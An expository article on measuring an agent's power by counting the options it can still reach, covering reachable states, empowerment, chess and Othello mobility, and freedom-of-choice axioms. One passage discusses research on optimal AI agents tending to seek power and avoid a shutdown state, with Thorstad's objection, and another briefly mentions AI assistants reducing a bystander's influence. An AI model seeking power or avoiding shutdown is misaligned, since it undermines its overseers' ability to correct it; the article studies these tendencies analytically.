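# Measuring an agent's power by the options it can still reach

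## What is counted when power is measured by options

One way to measure an agent's power is to count what it can still do. The agent may be a person, a firm, a chess program or a robot, and the count may cover its legal moves, the items on its menu or the situations it can still reach. Game programmers, economists, social choice theorists and AI researchers arrived at such counts largely independently. Part of the appeal is that options can be counted without knowing what the agent wants, but the result depends heavily on the choice of what to count.

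A person stands in a corridor with three doors. Two open into the same kitchen, and the third opens into a library. The kitchen leads to a garden and a cellar, while the library leads only to the garden. Every door locks behind the person, who can also stay put at any point. How many options does the person have over the next two steps?

The person has four moves available now, which are to go through one of three doors or to stay. After two steps, the person could be in any of five rooms: the corridor, kitchen, library, garden or cellar. There are twelve two-step courses of action, or eight if it doesn't matter which kitchen door the person used. If the person only wants somewhere to spend the afternoon, there may be just three options, since few people would choose the corridor or the cellar.

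These totals are all correct, but they respond to different changes. If a builder bricks up one of the two kitchen doors, the moves drop from four to three and the courses of action from twelve to eight, but the number of rooms stays at five and the menu at three. Whether the person has lost any power therefore depends on which total one uses to measure it.

### States, actions and the reachable set

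Researchers usually make such counts exact by describing the situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts in steps. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. In the corridor example, it is the room the person is in. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For a door that always opens, the chance of reaching the next room is 1. For a door that sticks half the time, it is 1/2, and the person otherwise stays in the same room. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on what happened earlier.

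In the standard cycle described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent observes the state and selects an action. It receives a reward, a number for how good the immediate result is, and the environment moves to a new state according to the transition probabilities. The cycle repeats for a fixed number of steps or forever, in which case a discount factor gives later rewards less weight. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, such as "from the corridor take the library door, and from the library stay". The horizon is the number of future steps that a measure covers.

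A pure count of options has no use for the reward, so one can strike it out and keep the rest. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, call what remains a rewardless process. It is essentially a map of which states lead where. From that map one can read off the reachable set, meaning all states the agent has some chance of arriving at within the horizon. For a starting state $s$ and a horizon of $H$ steps:

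$$R_H(s) = \{\, s' : P^{\pi}(S_t = s' \mid S_0 = s) > 0 \ \text{for some policy } \pi \text{ and some } t \le H \,\}$$

A state $s'$ is in the reachable set if at least one policy has a nonzero probability of reaching it within $H$ steps. In the corridor, this set contains three states at a horizon of one and five at a horizon of two.

Published definitions differ in small ways that can change the total. Turner and colleagues count the states an agent can reach in *exactly* $t$ steps. This makes no difference if the person in the corridor may stay put. If staying is forbidden, only the garden and the cellar are possible after exactly two steps, although the person starts in or passes through five rooms. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a reachable set with no horizon. Because the formula requires only a probability greater than zero, a room whose door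 opens one time in a thousand counts the same as a room whose door always opens.

A larger problem is how to divide the world into states. The kitchen counted as one state above, but it could equally count as four, one for each chair. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires, for a related measure, that anyone who compares two systems report how finely they divided the world and keep that division fixed. Plain counts need the same rule, because without it one could double an agent's count of options just by dividing the kitchen into more states.

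### Entropy and mutual information

Some measures replace the count with a quantity from information theory, which itself began with a count. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, observed that when all messages in a finite set are equally likely, the number of messages, or any function that rises with it, can serve as a measure of the information that one message conveys. Shannon preferred the logarithm. A relay has two positions, so adding one to a bank of relays doubles the number of possible states, and it seems natural to say that the bank's capacity has gone up by one unit. With logarithms to base 2, that unit is the bit. On this measure, two punched cards hold twice as much as one, as most people would expect.

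When outcomes are not equally likely, the measure becomes entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before one sees it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. *Entropy and Mutual Information* (Learned-Miller, 2013) also describes a loaded die that comes up as a two on 90% of rolls. If the other five faces share the remaining 10% evenly, its entropy is about 0.70 bits, which is less than the coin's. Both dice can still land on any of six faces, so counting possible outcomes doesn't distinguish them. The entropy of $n$ outcomes is at most $\log_2 n$, and it equals $\log_2 n$ only when all of them are equally likely.

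Mutual information measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about $Y$ minus the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains, on average, once $X$ is known:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Let $X$ be the roll of a fair die and $Y$ whether the roll is even. Before the roll, the uncertainty about $Y$ is 1 bit. Seeing the roll removes all of it, so the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is 1 bit. The result is the same in the other direction, because learning whether the roll is even cuts the possible faces from six to three and the uncertainty about $X$ from 2.58 bits to 1.58. The mutual information between the rolls of two separate dice is zero, because knowing one roll doesn't help predict the other.

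### Three families of measure

Option-based measures of power fall into three families. Option counts, the simplest family, give the number of moves, menu items or reachable states without weighting them by how good or dependable they are.

Utility-based measures describe how well the agent could do from its current state. They require an assumption about what outcomes are worth, even if only a distribution over possible values. Turner and colleagues propose using average optimal value, which is the value of acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions.

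Information-based metrics measure how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens afterward. The best known is empowerment, which is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to its later state.

Counts and information can agree closely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, show that empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states when each action has one certain result. The two measures differ once something other than the agent decides the result. Suppose a porter stands in the corridor, ignores the person's actions, and picks their destination by lot from the five rooms. All five are still reachable in the formula's sense, so the option count is unchanged, but the mutual information between the person's actions and the room they end up in is now zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) raises this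 as a practical problem for AI assistants, which can reduce a bystander's influence while every state stays accessible. A measure based on reachability will not detect that loss.

The families overlap. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts by scoring how well a person can attain each possible goal, from 0 to 1. These scores are a kind of utility, but the paper combines them on a logarithmic scale so that the result is directly comparable with empowerment.

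### What one more option is worth

A simple calculation gives one estimate of how much better off an agent is with ten options than with two, and several existing measures of power use it or something similar.

Suppose $n$ outcomes are available and each has a value somewhere between 0 and 1. Every value in that range is equally likely, and the value of one outcome says nothing about the value of another. The agent sees all the values and takes the best. The chance that a single outcome is worth at most $x$ is then $x$. Because the values are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them are worth at most $x$ is $x^n$, and this is also the chance that the *best* is worth at most $x$. The average value of the best is the area under the chance of exceeding $x$:

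$$E[\text{best of } n] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The same result can be found without the integral. Placing $n$ random points on a ruler of length 1 divides it into $n+1$ pieces, each with an average length of $1/(n+1)$. The highest point is one piece short of the end, so its average position is $n/(n+1)$.

| Options | Bits (log₂ n) | Average value of the best | Gain from the last option added |
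|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 10/11 = 0.909 | 0.009 |

Suppose each option's value is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the best. Each added option is then worth less than the one before. Going from $n$ options to $n+1$ adds $1/((n+1)(n+2))$ to the expected value, so the second option is worth about eighteen times as much as the tenth. An agent assigned an option at random can expect 1/2 however many options there are. The value of being able to choose is the amount by which the choosing agent's expected value exceeds 1/2.

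The totals in all three columns rise with $n$, so they rank any two fixed situations the same way. But maximizing their averages can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. For example, one route might lead to a hall with five rooms, while another leads with equal chance to a hall with one room or ten. An agent that maximizes the average count chooses the second route, which averages 5.5 rooms rather than 5. An agent that maximizes average bits chooses the first route, by 2.32 to 1.66, as does one that maximizes the average value of the best room, by 0.83 to 0.70.

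The formula rests on two assumptions that critics of option-based measures often attack. One is that the values of the options are independent. If two of the corridor's three doors lead to the same kitchen, a person who must leave by one of them has only two values to choose between, so the choice is worth 2/3 rather than 3/4. Likewise, a hundred identical hotel rooms are worth no more than one. Thorstad bases an objection on this. In the toy worlds of Turner and colleagues, being shut down is a single state that the agent never leaves, and most goals favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large cluster of connected, harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If we count options, most goals now favour entering Dreamland. One can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all those states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this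 reply, but it abandons the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

The other assumption is equal spread: every outcome's value has the same range and the same odds within it. If one outcome can be worth anything from 0 to 1, and a second anything from 0 to only 0.1, the pair is worth about 0.502 on average. The second option adds only about 0.002, compared with 0.167 in the table. The shape of the common spread matters too. If each outcome has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, ten options are worth about 9.6 times as much as one, so a plain count is nearly the right measure. Returns still diminish, as they do for any independent values with the same non-trivial spread, but only slightly over the first ten options.

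Turner and colleagues wrote that they could prove little of interest without identically distributed rewards, since a suitably tailored distribution could favour any part of the environment. The link between information and utility depends on a similar condition. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove that in worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward it did not know in advance. The proof requires a distribution of rewards that favours no direction over another. They show that when the distribution is lopsided, a state can have high empowerment and offer no such advantage.

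## Counting legal moves in chess and other game programs

A player's mobility is the number of legal moves they have in a position. It is the most literal of the option counts, since a program can calculate it from the rules alone. Claude Shannon published a design for a chess computer in 1950. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, reports one of its principles, that the side with greater mobility has the better game, other things equal. Shannon listed fifteen features for the machine to evaluate. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater thought mobility might replace many of them, and used records of master games to test this.

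### Slater's tournament statistics

Slater (1950), in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, took games from five tournaments and two matches, from St. Petersburg in 1914 to the Alekhine–Euwe match of the 1930s, and looked at the position at the 20th move. To value a kind of position, Slater used the results of the games that contained it:

$$f(P) = \frac{w - b}{w + d + b}$$

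Here $w$, $d$ and $b$ are the numbers of White wins, draws and Black wins. A value of 1 means White always won, and −1 means Black always did. Positions where White was a pawn ahead had a value of +0.27, and those where Black was a pawn ahead had −0.21. But one side or the other had won material by the 20th move in only 98 of 350 games, so a program that counted only pieces would have little basis for comparing positions during most of the opening.

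Slater's alternative was a mobility advantage, $M$. The paper prints it as the plain difference between the two sides' legal moves but gives it limits of +1 and −1, which makes sense only if one divides by the total:

$$M = \frac{\text{White's moves} - \text{Black's moves}}{\text{White's moves} + \text{Black's moves}}$$

Among games in which neither side had won material by the 20th move, the results lay close to a straight line:

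$$f(P) = 0.086 + 1.658\,M$$

The constant is the value White can expect when the counts are equal. On this line, 40 moves for White against 32 for Black gives $M = 0.11$ and a value of 0.27, the same as an extra pawn. Black would need something like 33 moves to White's 23 to be as well off as with an extra pawn.

Slater's sample sizes appear inconsistent. Slater fits the line to 380 games without a material advantage, but removing the 98 games with a material advantage from the 350 would leave only 252. At least one of these figures must be a mistake or refer to a different sample.

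Slater also tested how well mobility sorts games into White wins, draws and Black wins. Random sorting, with the three results equally common, gives an error of 89 points per hundred games. This figure is consistent with counting one point for mistaking a win for a draw and two for mistaking a win for a loss, which gives an average error of 8/9 of a point per game. Ranking the games by $M$ at the 20th move reduces the error to 63, and adding material reduces it to 55.

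Slater called this efficiency "rather low", but some of the remaining error comes from players who go on to lose won positions. From Alekhine's published annotations, Slater estimated that such mistakes account for 40 points per hundred. If no reading of the position could bring the error much below 40, mobility alone removes about half of the error that can be removed.

Slater concluded that a computer might play tolerable chess if it handled immediate tactics and otherwise maximized its lead in mobility over a series of moves.

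### Turing's laundry and Good's tactics

MacDonald, Stumpers and Alan Turing each raised doubts in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Turing's doubt matters most for option counts. He accepted that mobility is a useful sign of who is ahead in normal play, but said it does not follow that a player should try to maximize it. He compared maximizing mobility to collecting statistics on the laundry of men in various positions and deciding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a large number of shirts to the wash each week.

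Slater took this to mean that strategic advantage produces mobility, rather than the other way round, and disagreed. He replied that a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other advantage can be detected, and that mobility also decides the game, because checkmate leaves the loser with no legal moves.

The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks, because mobility could precede winning without causing it, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm. To answer Turing, one would have to make some players pursue mobility and see whether they win more often. Turing asked for roughly this kind of experiment in the same remarks and recommended "paper machines", in which a person writes down fixed rules for choosing moves and then plays by them.

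The statistician I. J. Good worried instead that mobility, though it might be enough to judge a quiet position, takes too little account of tactics. Suppose Black's king stands in the corner on h8 behind a pawn on h7, and White puts an unprotected queen on g7, giving check. If no other black piece can take the queen, Black has exactly one legal move, which is to take it with the king. If White has 30 moves, $M$ is 0.94 and Slater's line gives a value of 1.64, on a scale where a certain win is 1, even though White has just given away a queen. Good proposed that the machine follow every forcing sequence of moves until the position became quiet and only then apply something like mobility. Slater agreed that a program would need to do this.

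F. L. Stumpers also objected that players such as Réti and Alekhine had shown in the 1920s that space and mobility bring responsibilities too. He said that in Alekhine's Defence a knight moves around the board without adding to its side's mobility. Slater replied that chess has its fashions.

Later statistics strengthened the evidence for the correlation but did not explain it. *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, by Levene and Fenner, reports that Hartmann's analysis, published in 1987, found a strong correlation in chess between the number of choices a player has per move and the proportion of games won. Levene and Fenner point out that Hartmann, like Slater, summarized individual moves and did not test what happens when a player keeps a lead in mobility for several moves in a row.

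Barthelemy (2023), in *Statistical analysis of chess games*, counted legal moves in 2,977 games from the 2021 world rapid and blitz championships and found that winners generally end up with more of them. This is partly because winners tend to have more pieces left, a complication that Slater avoided by excluding games with a material advantage. But Barthelemy also describes a 2022 grandmaster game in which Black gained mobility while losing material. Black gave up a rook for a knight at move 25, which opened a long diagonal. Black then had more legal moves than White, whose position was soon lost.

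*Challenging that Mobility is Fundamental*, a 1987 *ICCA Journal* article, comes close to Turing's position. It accepts that mobility, under several definitions, correlates highly with good positions and with winning, but denies that mobility is fundamental. It proposes other definitions as more useful and argues that an elaborate second-order analysis of mobility is not worth the effort.

### Why counting moves works at all

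Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play* that classic game programs combine a search function, which looks ahead, with an evaluation function, which scores each board position. The minimax procedure connects them by scoring the positions at the end of the search and working backwards, taking the highest score where White is to move and the lowest where Black is. An experiment with random numbers suggests that mobility, the number of legal moves a player has, is more than a symptom of a strong position.

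Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the evaluation function of a chess program with random numbers. The program played at random when it searched one move ahead, but its strength rose rapidly when it searched deeper, even though the scores at the end of the search were still random.

A player with more moves has more random scores to choose from. Suppose White has two moves, the first leaving Black two replies and the second leaving Black five. Each of the seven resulting positions gets a random score, and Black will choose the lowest score available. The lowest of all seven is equally likely to be in any of the seven positions, so there is a 5/7 chance that it follows White's second move. When it does, White prefers the first move. The program therefore picks the move that leaves Black fewer replies about 71% of the time, even though it never counts them.

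When the program looks one step further ahead, White's own choices also matter. White picks the continuation with the highest score, and the highest of $n$ random scores averages $n/(n+1)$ of the maximum possible score, as in the corridor calculation. Levene and Fenner work through a small tree with two moves, a and b. After a, Black has two replies and White then has three continuations, while after b, Black has three replies and White then has two continuations. Move a is better for White because it gives Black fewer replies and White more continuations.

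With only two possible scores, there are 4,096 ways to score the tree's twelve end positions. Move a is best or tied for best in 3,691 of them, and b in 2,283. If the scores are fine enough that ties almost never happen, the program chooses a about 75% of the time.

Levene and Fenner prove the general result, which they call the domination theorem. One move dominates another if, at every later step within the search, it gives White at least as many legal moves and Black at most as many. If at least one of these numbers differs, random minimaxing is more likely to select the dominating move. The proof assumes that all positions at the same depth after a given move have the same number of legal moves. If every position in the tree has the same number of moves, the effect disappears and the program chooses at random.

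This theorem describes which moves the program selects. To conclude that they are good moves, Levene and Fenner add what they call the mobility assumption, that a move is better the more it restricts the opponent and the less it restricts the player who makes it. The chess experiment is some evidence for that assumption. Random scores contain no information about the position, so the added strength has to come from the shape of the tree. Deeper search would also help a program spot checkmates, but Beal and Smith allowed for this by letting the shallower player recognize finished games to the same depth. So a program that in effect pursues mobility does gain from it. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Turing's objection, but the comparison was with very weak play, which is easy to improve on.

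The theorem does not cover cases where one move restricts the opponent more and another leaves the player more freedom. Levene and Fenner change their example so that move a gives White more continuations, while move b leaves Black only one reply. Move a is slightly more likely to come out best when there are two possible scores, but b is more likely to when there are three or more. Even in this toy setting, counting both sides' options does not give a fixed weight for White's options relative to Black's.

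### Restricting the opponent in Othello

Mobility matters most visibly in Othello. Two players place discs on a board, and the one with more discs at the end wins. *Overcoming the Weakest-Link Effect in LLM-Driven Program Optimization via Heterogeneous Edit Recombination* (2026) describes the rules. A move is legal only if it traps a line of one or more enemy discs between the new disc and another of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player must make a legal move if one is available and pass otherwise.

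Mobility matters because of the last rule. Corner squares are valuable because nobody can recapture a disc there, and the squares beside them are dangerous because playing there helps the opponent take the corner. Players avoid those dangerous squares in the middle of the game, but a player who runs out of safe moves has to use them, so strong players and programs try to leave the opponent as few moves as possible.

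They also avoid taking many discs early. The opponent may be able to trap a disc that is next to an empty square, so capturing many discs often gives the opponent new moves. Among early Othello programs, IAGO, written at Carnegie Mellon University around 1980, was better at limiting its opponent's mobility than The Moor, which had won a game against the world champion.

The scoring rule in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents learn games, combines weights for the squares with five points for every legal move by which one player leads the other. It ignores the number of discs until fewer than ten squares are empty, then adds three points for each disc of a player's lead. A player who is six discs ahead but four moves behind is therefore 20 points down on moves and discs combined in the middle of the game, but only two points down near the end. A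 sample program in *The Othello AI Arena* (2025), a test of how quickly AI systems adapt to unfamiliar boards, adds 100 points to any move that leaves the opponent unable to move.

Counting legal moves gives only a guess about who will win. *Othello is Solved* (2023) showed by computation that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly from the start. The paper describes solving every possible position as intractable, so a program that leaves the solved lines still needs a way to judge positions.

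### Mobility across 695 games

If mobility helps in both chess and Othello, it might also help a program play a game that nobody has studied. In the early 1990s Barney Pell wrote Metagamer, a program for playing chess-like games that were new to it. Pell explained in an online discussion that Metagamer derived the values of pieces directly from the rules, using principles based on how freely each piece can move.

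A simple way to estimate a chess piece's power is to count its moves on an empty board. Averaged over all 64 squares, a knight has 5.25 moves, a bishop 8.75, a rook 14 and a queen 22.75. This order is about right, but the usual values are 3 for both knight and bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, so the count overrates the bishop relative to the knight. A bishop can reach only squares of one colour, and other pieces block its path, while a knight jumps over them. Noam Elkies raised a harder case, the grasshopper, a piece from chess problems whose mobility depends on how many other pieces are on the board.

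Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test in *General Game Heuristic Prediction Based on Ludeme Descriptions*. They used Ludii, a software system with hundreds of traditional board games, and selected the 695 in which two or more players take turns and nothing is hidden. For each game they built programs that searched two moves ahead and scored positions by a single rule, such as "have more pieces" or "have more legal moves", then played the programs against one another. They also tested each rule in reverse, so one program favored positions with *fewer* legal moves.

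| Rule | Average wins | Sole best rule in | Average wins, reversed | Sole best, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material (own pieces) | 62.09% | 181 games | 39.88% | 12 games |
| Mobility (legal moves) | 57.75% | 65 games | 43.58% | 13 games |
| Influence (legal moves with distinct destinations) | 57.59% | 53 games | 44.70% | 6 games |
| No evaluation | 48.52% | 0 games | – | – |

This is close to the experiment needed to test Turing's objection, since the programs deliberately chose moves that increased their mobility. They won about nine percentage points more often than a program with no evaluation, so seeking mobility helps in most games. But counting pieces worked better on average and was the sole best rule in nearly three times as many games. In 13 games, no other rule did as well as trying to have fewer moves, so whether mobility helps or hurts depends on the game.

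Influence counts two moves to the same destination once, whereas mobility counts both, just as two doors can lead to the same room in the corridor example. On average this made almost no difference, although each version was the best rule in dozens of games where the other was not. Stephenson and colleagues also note that material and mobility tend to combine well, as Slater had found for chess. Because their programs looked only two moves ahead, the results are weak evidence of how useful either count would be to a program that searches deeply.

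*Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge* (Cohen-Solal, 2020) uses mobility as one of several possible rewards for programs that teach themselves by playing. The usual reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Rewarding mobility instead is a purer case of what Turing warned against, because it replaces the result with the indicator.

### A position where the count misleads

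In chess, a player must move even when every move does harm, a situation called zugzwang. In *6-man Chess and Zugzwangs*, Bleicher and Haworth searched the solved endings with up to six pieces for these unusual positions, in which having the move is a disadvantage.

In a well-known example, White has a king on d5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a king on f4 and a pawn on e5. The pawns block each other, and each king defends its own pawn while attacking the other. If it is White's turn, White has five legal moves, all by the king, to c4, c5, c6, d6 or e6. Each abandons the pawn on e4, so Black takes it and wins with the remaining pawn. If it is Black's turn, Black also has five moves, to e3, f3, g3, g4 or g5, and loses in the same way.

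The counts are equal, so $M$ is zero and Slater's line gives 0.086, a tiny edge for White. The true value is −1 if White has to move and +1 if Black does. When White has to move, having no legal moves would be better, because a player who cannot move and is not in check is stalemated, and the game is drawn. Stalemate also undercuts Slater's appeal to checkmate, since reducing the opponent's moves to zero wins the game only if the king is under attack.

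Such endings are rare, but a milder form of the problem is common. Barthelemy used the chess engine Stockfish to measure the gap between the best move and the second best. In quiet stretches the gap is small, often around a tenth of a pawn, and the player has a real choice. In others, one move is far better than the rest. At one point in a game between Ding and Nepomniachtchi at the 2023 world championship, Stockfish rated White's best move at +0.19 pawns and the second best at −0.58. Ding played a third move, rated at −0.65. Counting legal moves would have given all of White's moves equal weight, although only one kept the advantage.

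### What engines use now

Chess programmers dealt with part of this problem by refining the count. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program with a learned evaluation, explains how Stockfish handled mobility at the time. Each piece earned a bonus based on how many squares it could move to, excluding squares controlled by a less valuable enemy piece. A queen, for example, got no credit for a square where a knight could take it. The bonuses came from a table with an entry for each possible number of squares. After Costalba (2013) removed the unused entries in *Remove unreachable values in mobility table*, the knight had nine, for zero to eight squares, and the queen had 28. Such a table can make a trapped piece's first free square worth more than an active piece's last, whereas a plain count values every square equally.

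Stockfish dropped that table with the rest of its hand-written evaluation in version 16.1, in 2024, and now relies on a neural network. The developers still choose what the network receives as input. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, added inputs that make it easier to recognize which pieces are under threat, and was trained on more than 100 billion positions scored by another engine, Lc0. Stockfish 19, released later that year, removed some redundant threat inputs, added others for pairs of pawns, and was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points over its predecessor on Elo, the standard chess rating system.

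Smaller engines have made the same change. In the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026*, the programmer Eetu Rantala reported that the engine Ratsu gained 331 Elo points against its own earlier version when a network replaced the hand-written evaluation. A lead of that size corresponds to scoring about 87% of the available points. The gain is for the whole evaluation, so it does not show how much any mobility term contributed to the older version's weakness. It is also hard to tell whether the networks have learned something like mobility. Barthelemy describes modern engines as still "black boxes" whose grasp of strategic principles is unclear.

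## A theorem that ranks freedom of choice by the number of options

Chess programmers could check a count of moves against the results of games, but economists comparing how much freedom two people have lack any such score. They often start instead from principles that a ranking of menus, or sets of options, should satisfy, and work out which rankings satisfy them. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proposes three plausible principles and shows that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that orders menus by how many options they contain.

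A menu is a set of alternatives from which a person will pick exactly one, such as the careers open to a graduate. Economists usually value a menu by its best item. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, whose favourite career is civil engineering. On the usual view, Jill is as well off when engineering is the only career open to her as when she picks it from a wide range. Pattanaik and Xu wanted to rank menus by the freedom they offer, regardless of how the person uses it. They assumed that people get exactly the item they pick, so their ranking leaves out options with uncertain results.

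### The three axioms

Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be menus of items from a finite set $X$. $A \succsim B$ means that $A$ offers at least as much freedom as $B$, $A \succ B$ means that it offers more, and $A \sim B$ means that they offer the same. The ranking must be transitive, so if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.

Indifference between no-choice situations means that all menus with a single item tie, because none of them offers a choice:

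$$\{x\} \sim \{y\}$$

Strict monotonicity means that two different items offer more freedom than either of them alone:

$$\{x, y\} \succ \{x\}$$

Independence means that adding the same new item to two menus, or removing it from both, does not change how they compare. For any item $x$ that is in neither $A$ nor $B$:

$$A \succsim B \iff A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$$

The theorem is that a transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is the ranking by size:

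$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

### Why the axioms force a count

It is easy to check that ranking menus by size satisfies the axioms. Proving that no other ranking does is harder, but small menus are enough to see why none does.

For two menus $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$ with no item in common, the no-choice axiom gives $\{a\} \sim \{c\}$. By independence, adding $b$ to both sides gives $\{a,b\} \sim \{b,c\}$. The no-choice axiom also gives $\{b\} \sim \{d\}$, and adding $c$ to both sides gives $\{b,c\} \sim \{c,d\}$. By transitivity, $\{a,b\} \sim \{c,d\}$. If the two menus share an item, a single step is enough. All two-item menus therefore rank equally, and by strict monotonicity they rank above all one-item menus.

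Adding $c$ to both sides of $\{a,b\} \succ \{a\}$ gives $\{a,b,c\} \succ \{a,c\}$. Since all two-item menus tie, $\{a,b,c\}$ ranks above every one of them. The three-item menus also tie with one another. If two of them share an item, the pairs that remain without it tie, and adding it back to both preserves the tie. If they share no items, as with $\{a,b,c\}$ and $\{d,e,f\}$, the proof takes two steps. Adding $c$ to both sides of $\{a,b\} \sim \{d,e\}$ gives $\{a,b,c\} \sim \{c,d,e\}$, and adding $d$ to both sides of $\{c,e\} \sim \{e,f\}$ gives $\{c,d,e\} \sim \{d,e,f\}$, so $\{a,b,c\} \sim \{d,e,f\}$.

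The same steps work for menus of four or more items. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik give the full proof by induction in *Ranking Sets of Objects* (2001). The axioms imply that any two menus can be compared, so this doesn't have to be a separate assumption.

### The train and the two cars

Pattanaik and Xu did not recommend this ranking. In their summary, they call it the "naive principle of simply counting" options. Van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they regarded the theorem as a sort of impossibility result. The three axioms look reasonable but lead to a crude rule, so at least one of them must be rejected.

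Their own example compares a person who can travel only by train with one who can travel only in a blue car. By the no-choice axiom, the two have equal freedom. If each is also offered a red car, independence implies that they still have equal freedom, although one can choose between a train and a car while the other can choose only the colour of the car. Under independence, it matters whether an option is new to a menu, but not how much it differs from the options already there. By this count, a customer offered a car in fifty colours has far more freedom than someone who can choose among a train, a car and a ferry.

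Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence for this. Rejecting the no-choice axiom instead, so that the train and the blue car need not be equal, does not help once there is a second train. Suppose that {train, red car} offers more freedom than {blue car, red car} because the two cars are near-duplicates. By independence, we can remove the red car from both menus, so the train alone offers more than the blue car alone. By the same reasoning, {blue car, second train} offers more than {train, second train}, so the blue car alone offers more than the train alone. These conclusions contradict each other, so anyone who wants near-duplicates to count for less has to give up independence, whether or not they accept the no-choice axiom.

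Foster relaxed the axioms one at a time and concluded that the weak point is instead the no-choice axiom, which is mainly responsible for the ranking by count. Strict monotonicity matters little. If one requires only that a second item never *reduces* freedom, just one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If one also drops the half of independence that concerns removing items, the only possible rankings are counts with a ceiling. With a ceiling of three, for example, three items beat two, but ten items are no better than three.

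That explains why the quality of the items doesn't affect the ranking, but it doesn't solve the problem of the cars. Foster keeps the half of independence used to add the red car to both menus, and considers it fundamental to the idea of freedom. Together with the no-choice axiom, that half still makes the two menus tie.

Dropping only the no-choice axiom has a similar limitation. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) shows in *Freedom of choice* that one can then give each option any positive weight and rank menus by their total weight. An option that involves starvation could have a weight close to zero. But a red car would still add the same amount to a menu with a blue car as to a menu without one.

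### Options that nobody would choose

The economist Amartya Sen objected to the axioms for a different reason. Barberà and colleagues quote his example of a person going home from the office, who in one case may hop on one leg but not walk, and in the other may walk but not hop. The no-choice axiom implies that the person has as much effective freedom in the first case as in the second, which Sen found "absurd". Strict monotonicity is open to the same objection, since permission to hop adds little for someone who can already walk.

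Sen concluded that one cannot assess freedom without considering preferences. But if a person's preferences are fixed and known, it is hard to see why anything except the best item on a menu should matter. Sen's 1991 ranking, as Foster describes it, makes the other items count by comparing menus item by item. Menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if one can pair each item on B with its own item on A that is at least as good. Suppose a person prefers walking to cycling, cycling to the bus and the bus to hopping. Then {walk, bus} offers more freedom than {cycle, hop}. The ranking cannot order {walk, hop} and {cycle, bus}, because walking is better than cycling but hopping is worse than the bus. With five items and no ties in preference, Foster puts the share of comparisons left open at about 15%.

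In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden had proposed judging freedom of choice by what reasonable people might prefer in the person's position, rather than by what this particular person prefers. An item is significant in a menu if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else there. Adding a significant item should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged.

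Jones and Sugden proved that these two principles conflict with the no-choice axiom, which they had proposed before Pattanaik and Xu did. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Adding walking to {hop} adds a significant item, so {walk, hop} offers more than {hop}. Adding hopping to {walk} adds an insignificant item, so {walk, hop} offers the same as {walk}. So {walk} offers more than {hop}, but under the no-choice axiom they offer the same.

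Sugden later argued that the principle about significant items does not fit one common reason for valuing choice, that choosing exercises a person's judgement. Choosing among three evenly matched careers may take a lot of thought, but adding a fourth that is obviously better may leave nothing to think about. Gustafsson, in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, uses a variation on the theorem to argue that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake.

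In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu proposed counting only the items that at least one reasonable person would rank best on the menu. By this rule {walk, hop} scores 1, so adding hopping to walking no longer raises the score. But {hop} also scores 1, because the only item on a menu is automatically the best one, so the rule still ranks {hop} equal to {walk}, as Sen had originally complained. They therefore characterized another rule, which first removes any item if every reasonable person would prefer something on the other menu. When the two menus are compared under this rule, {walk} scores 1 and {hop} scores 0.

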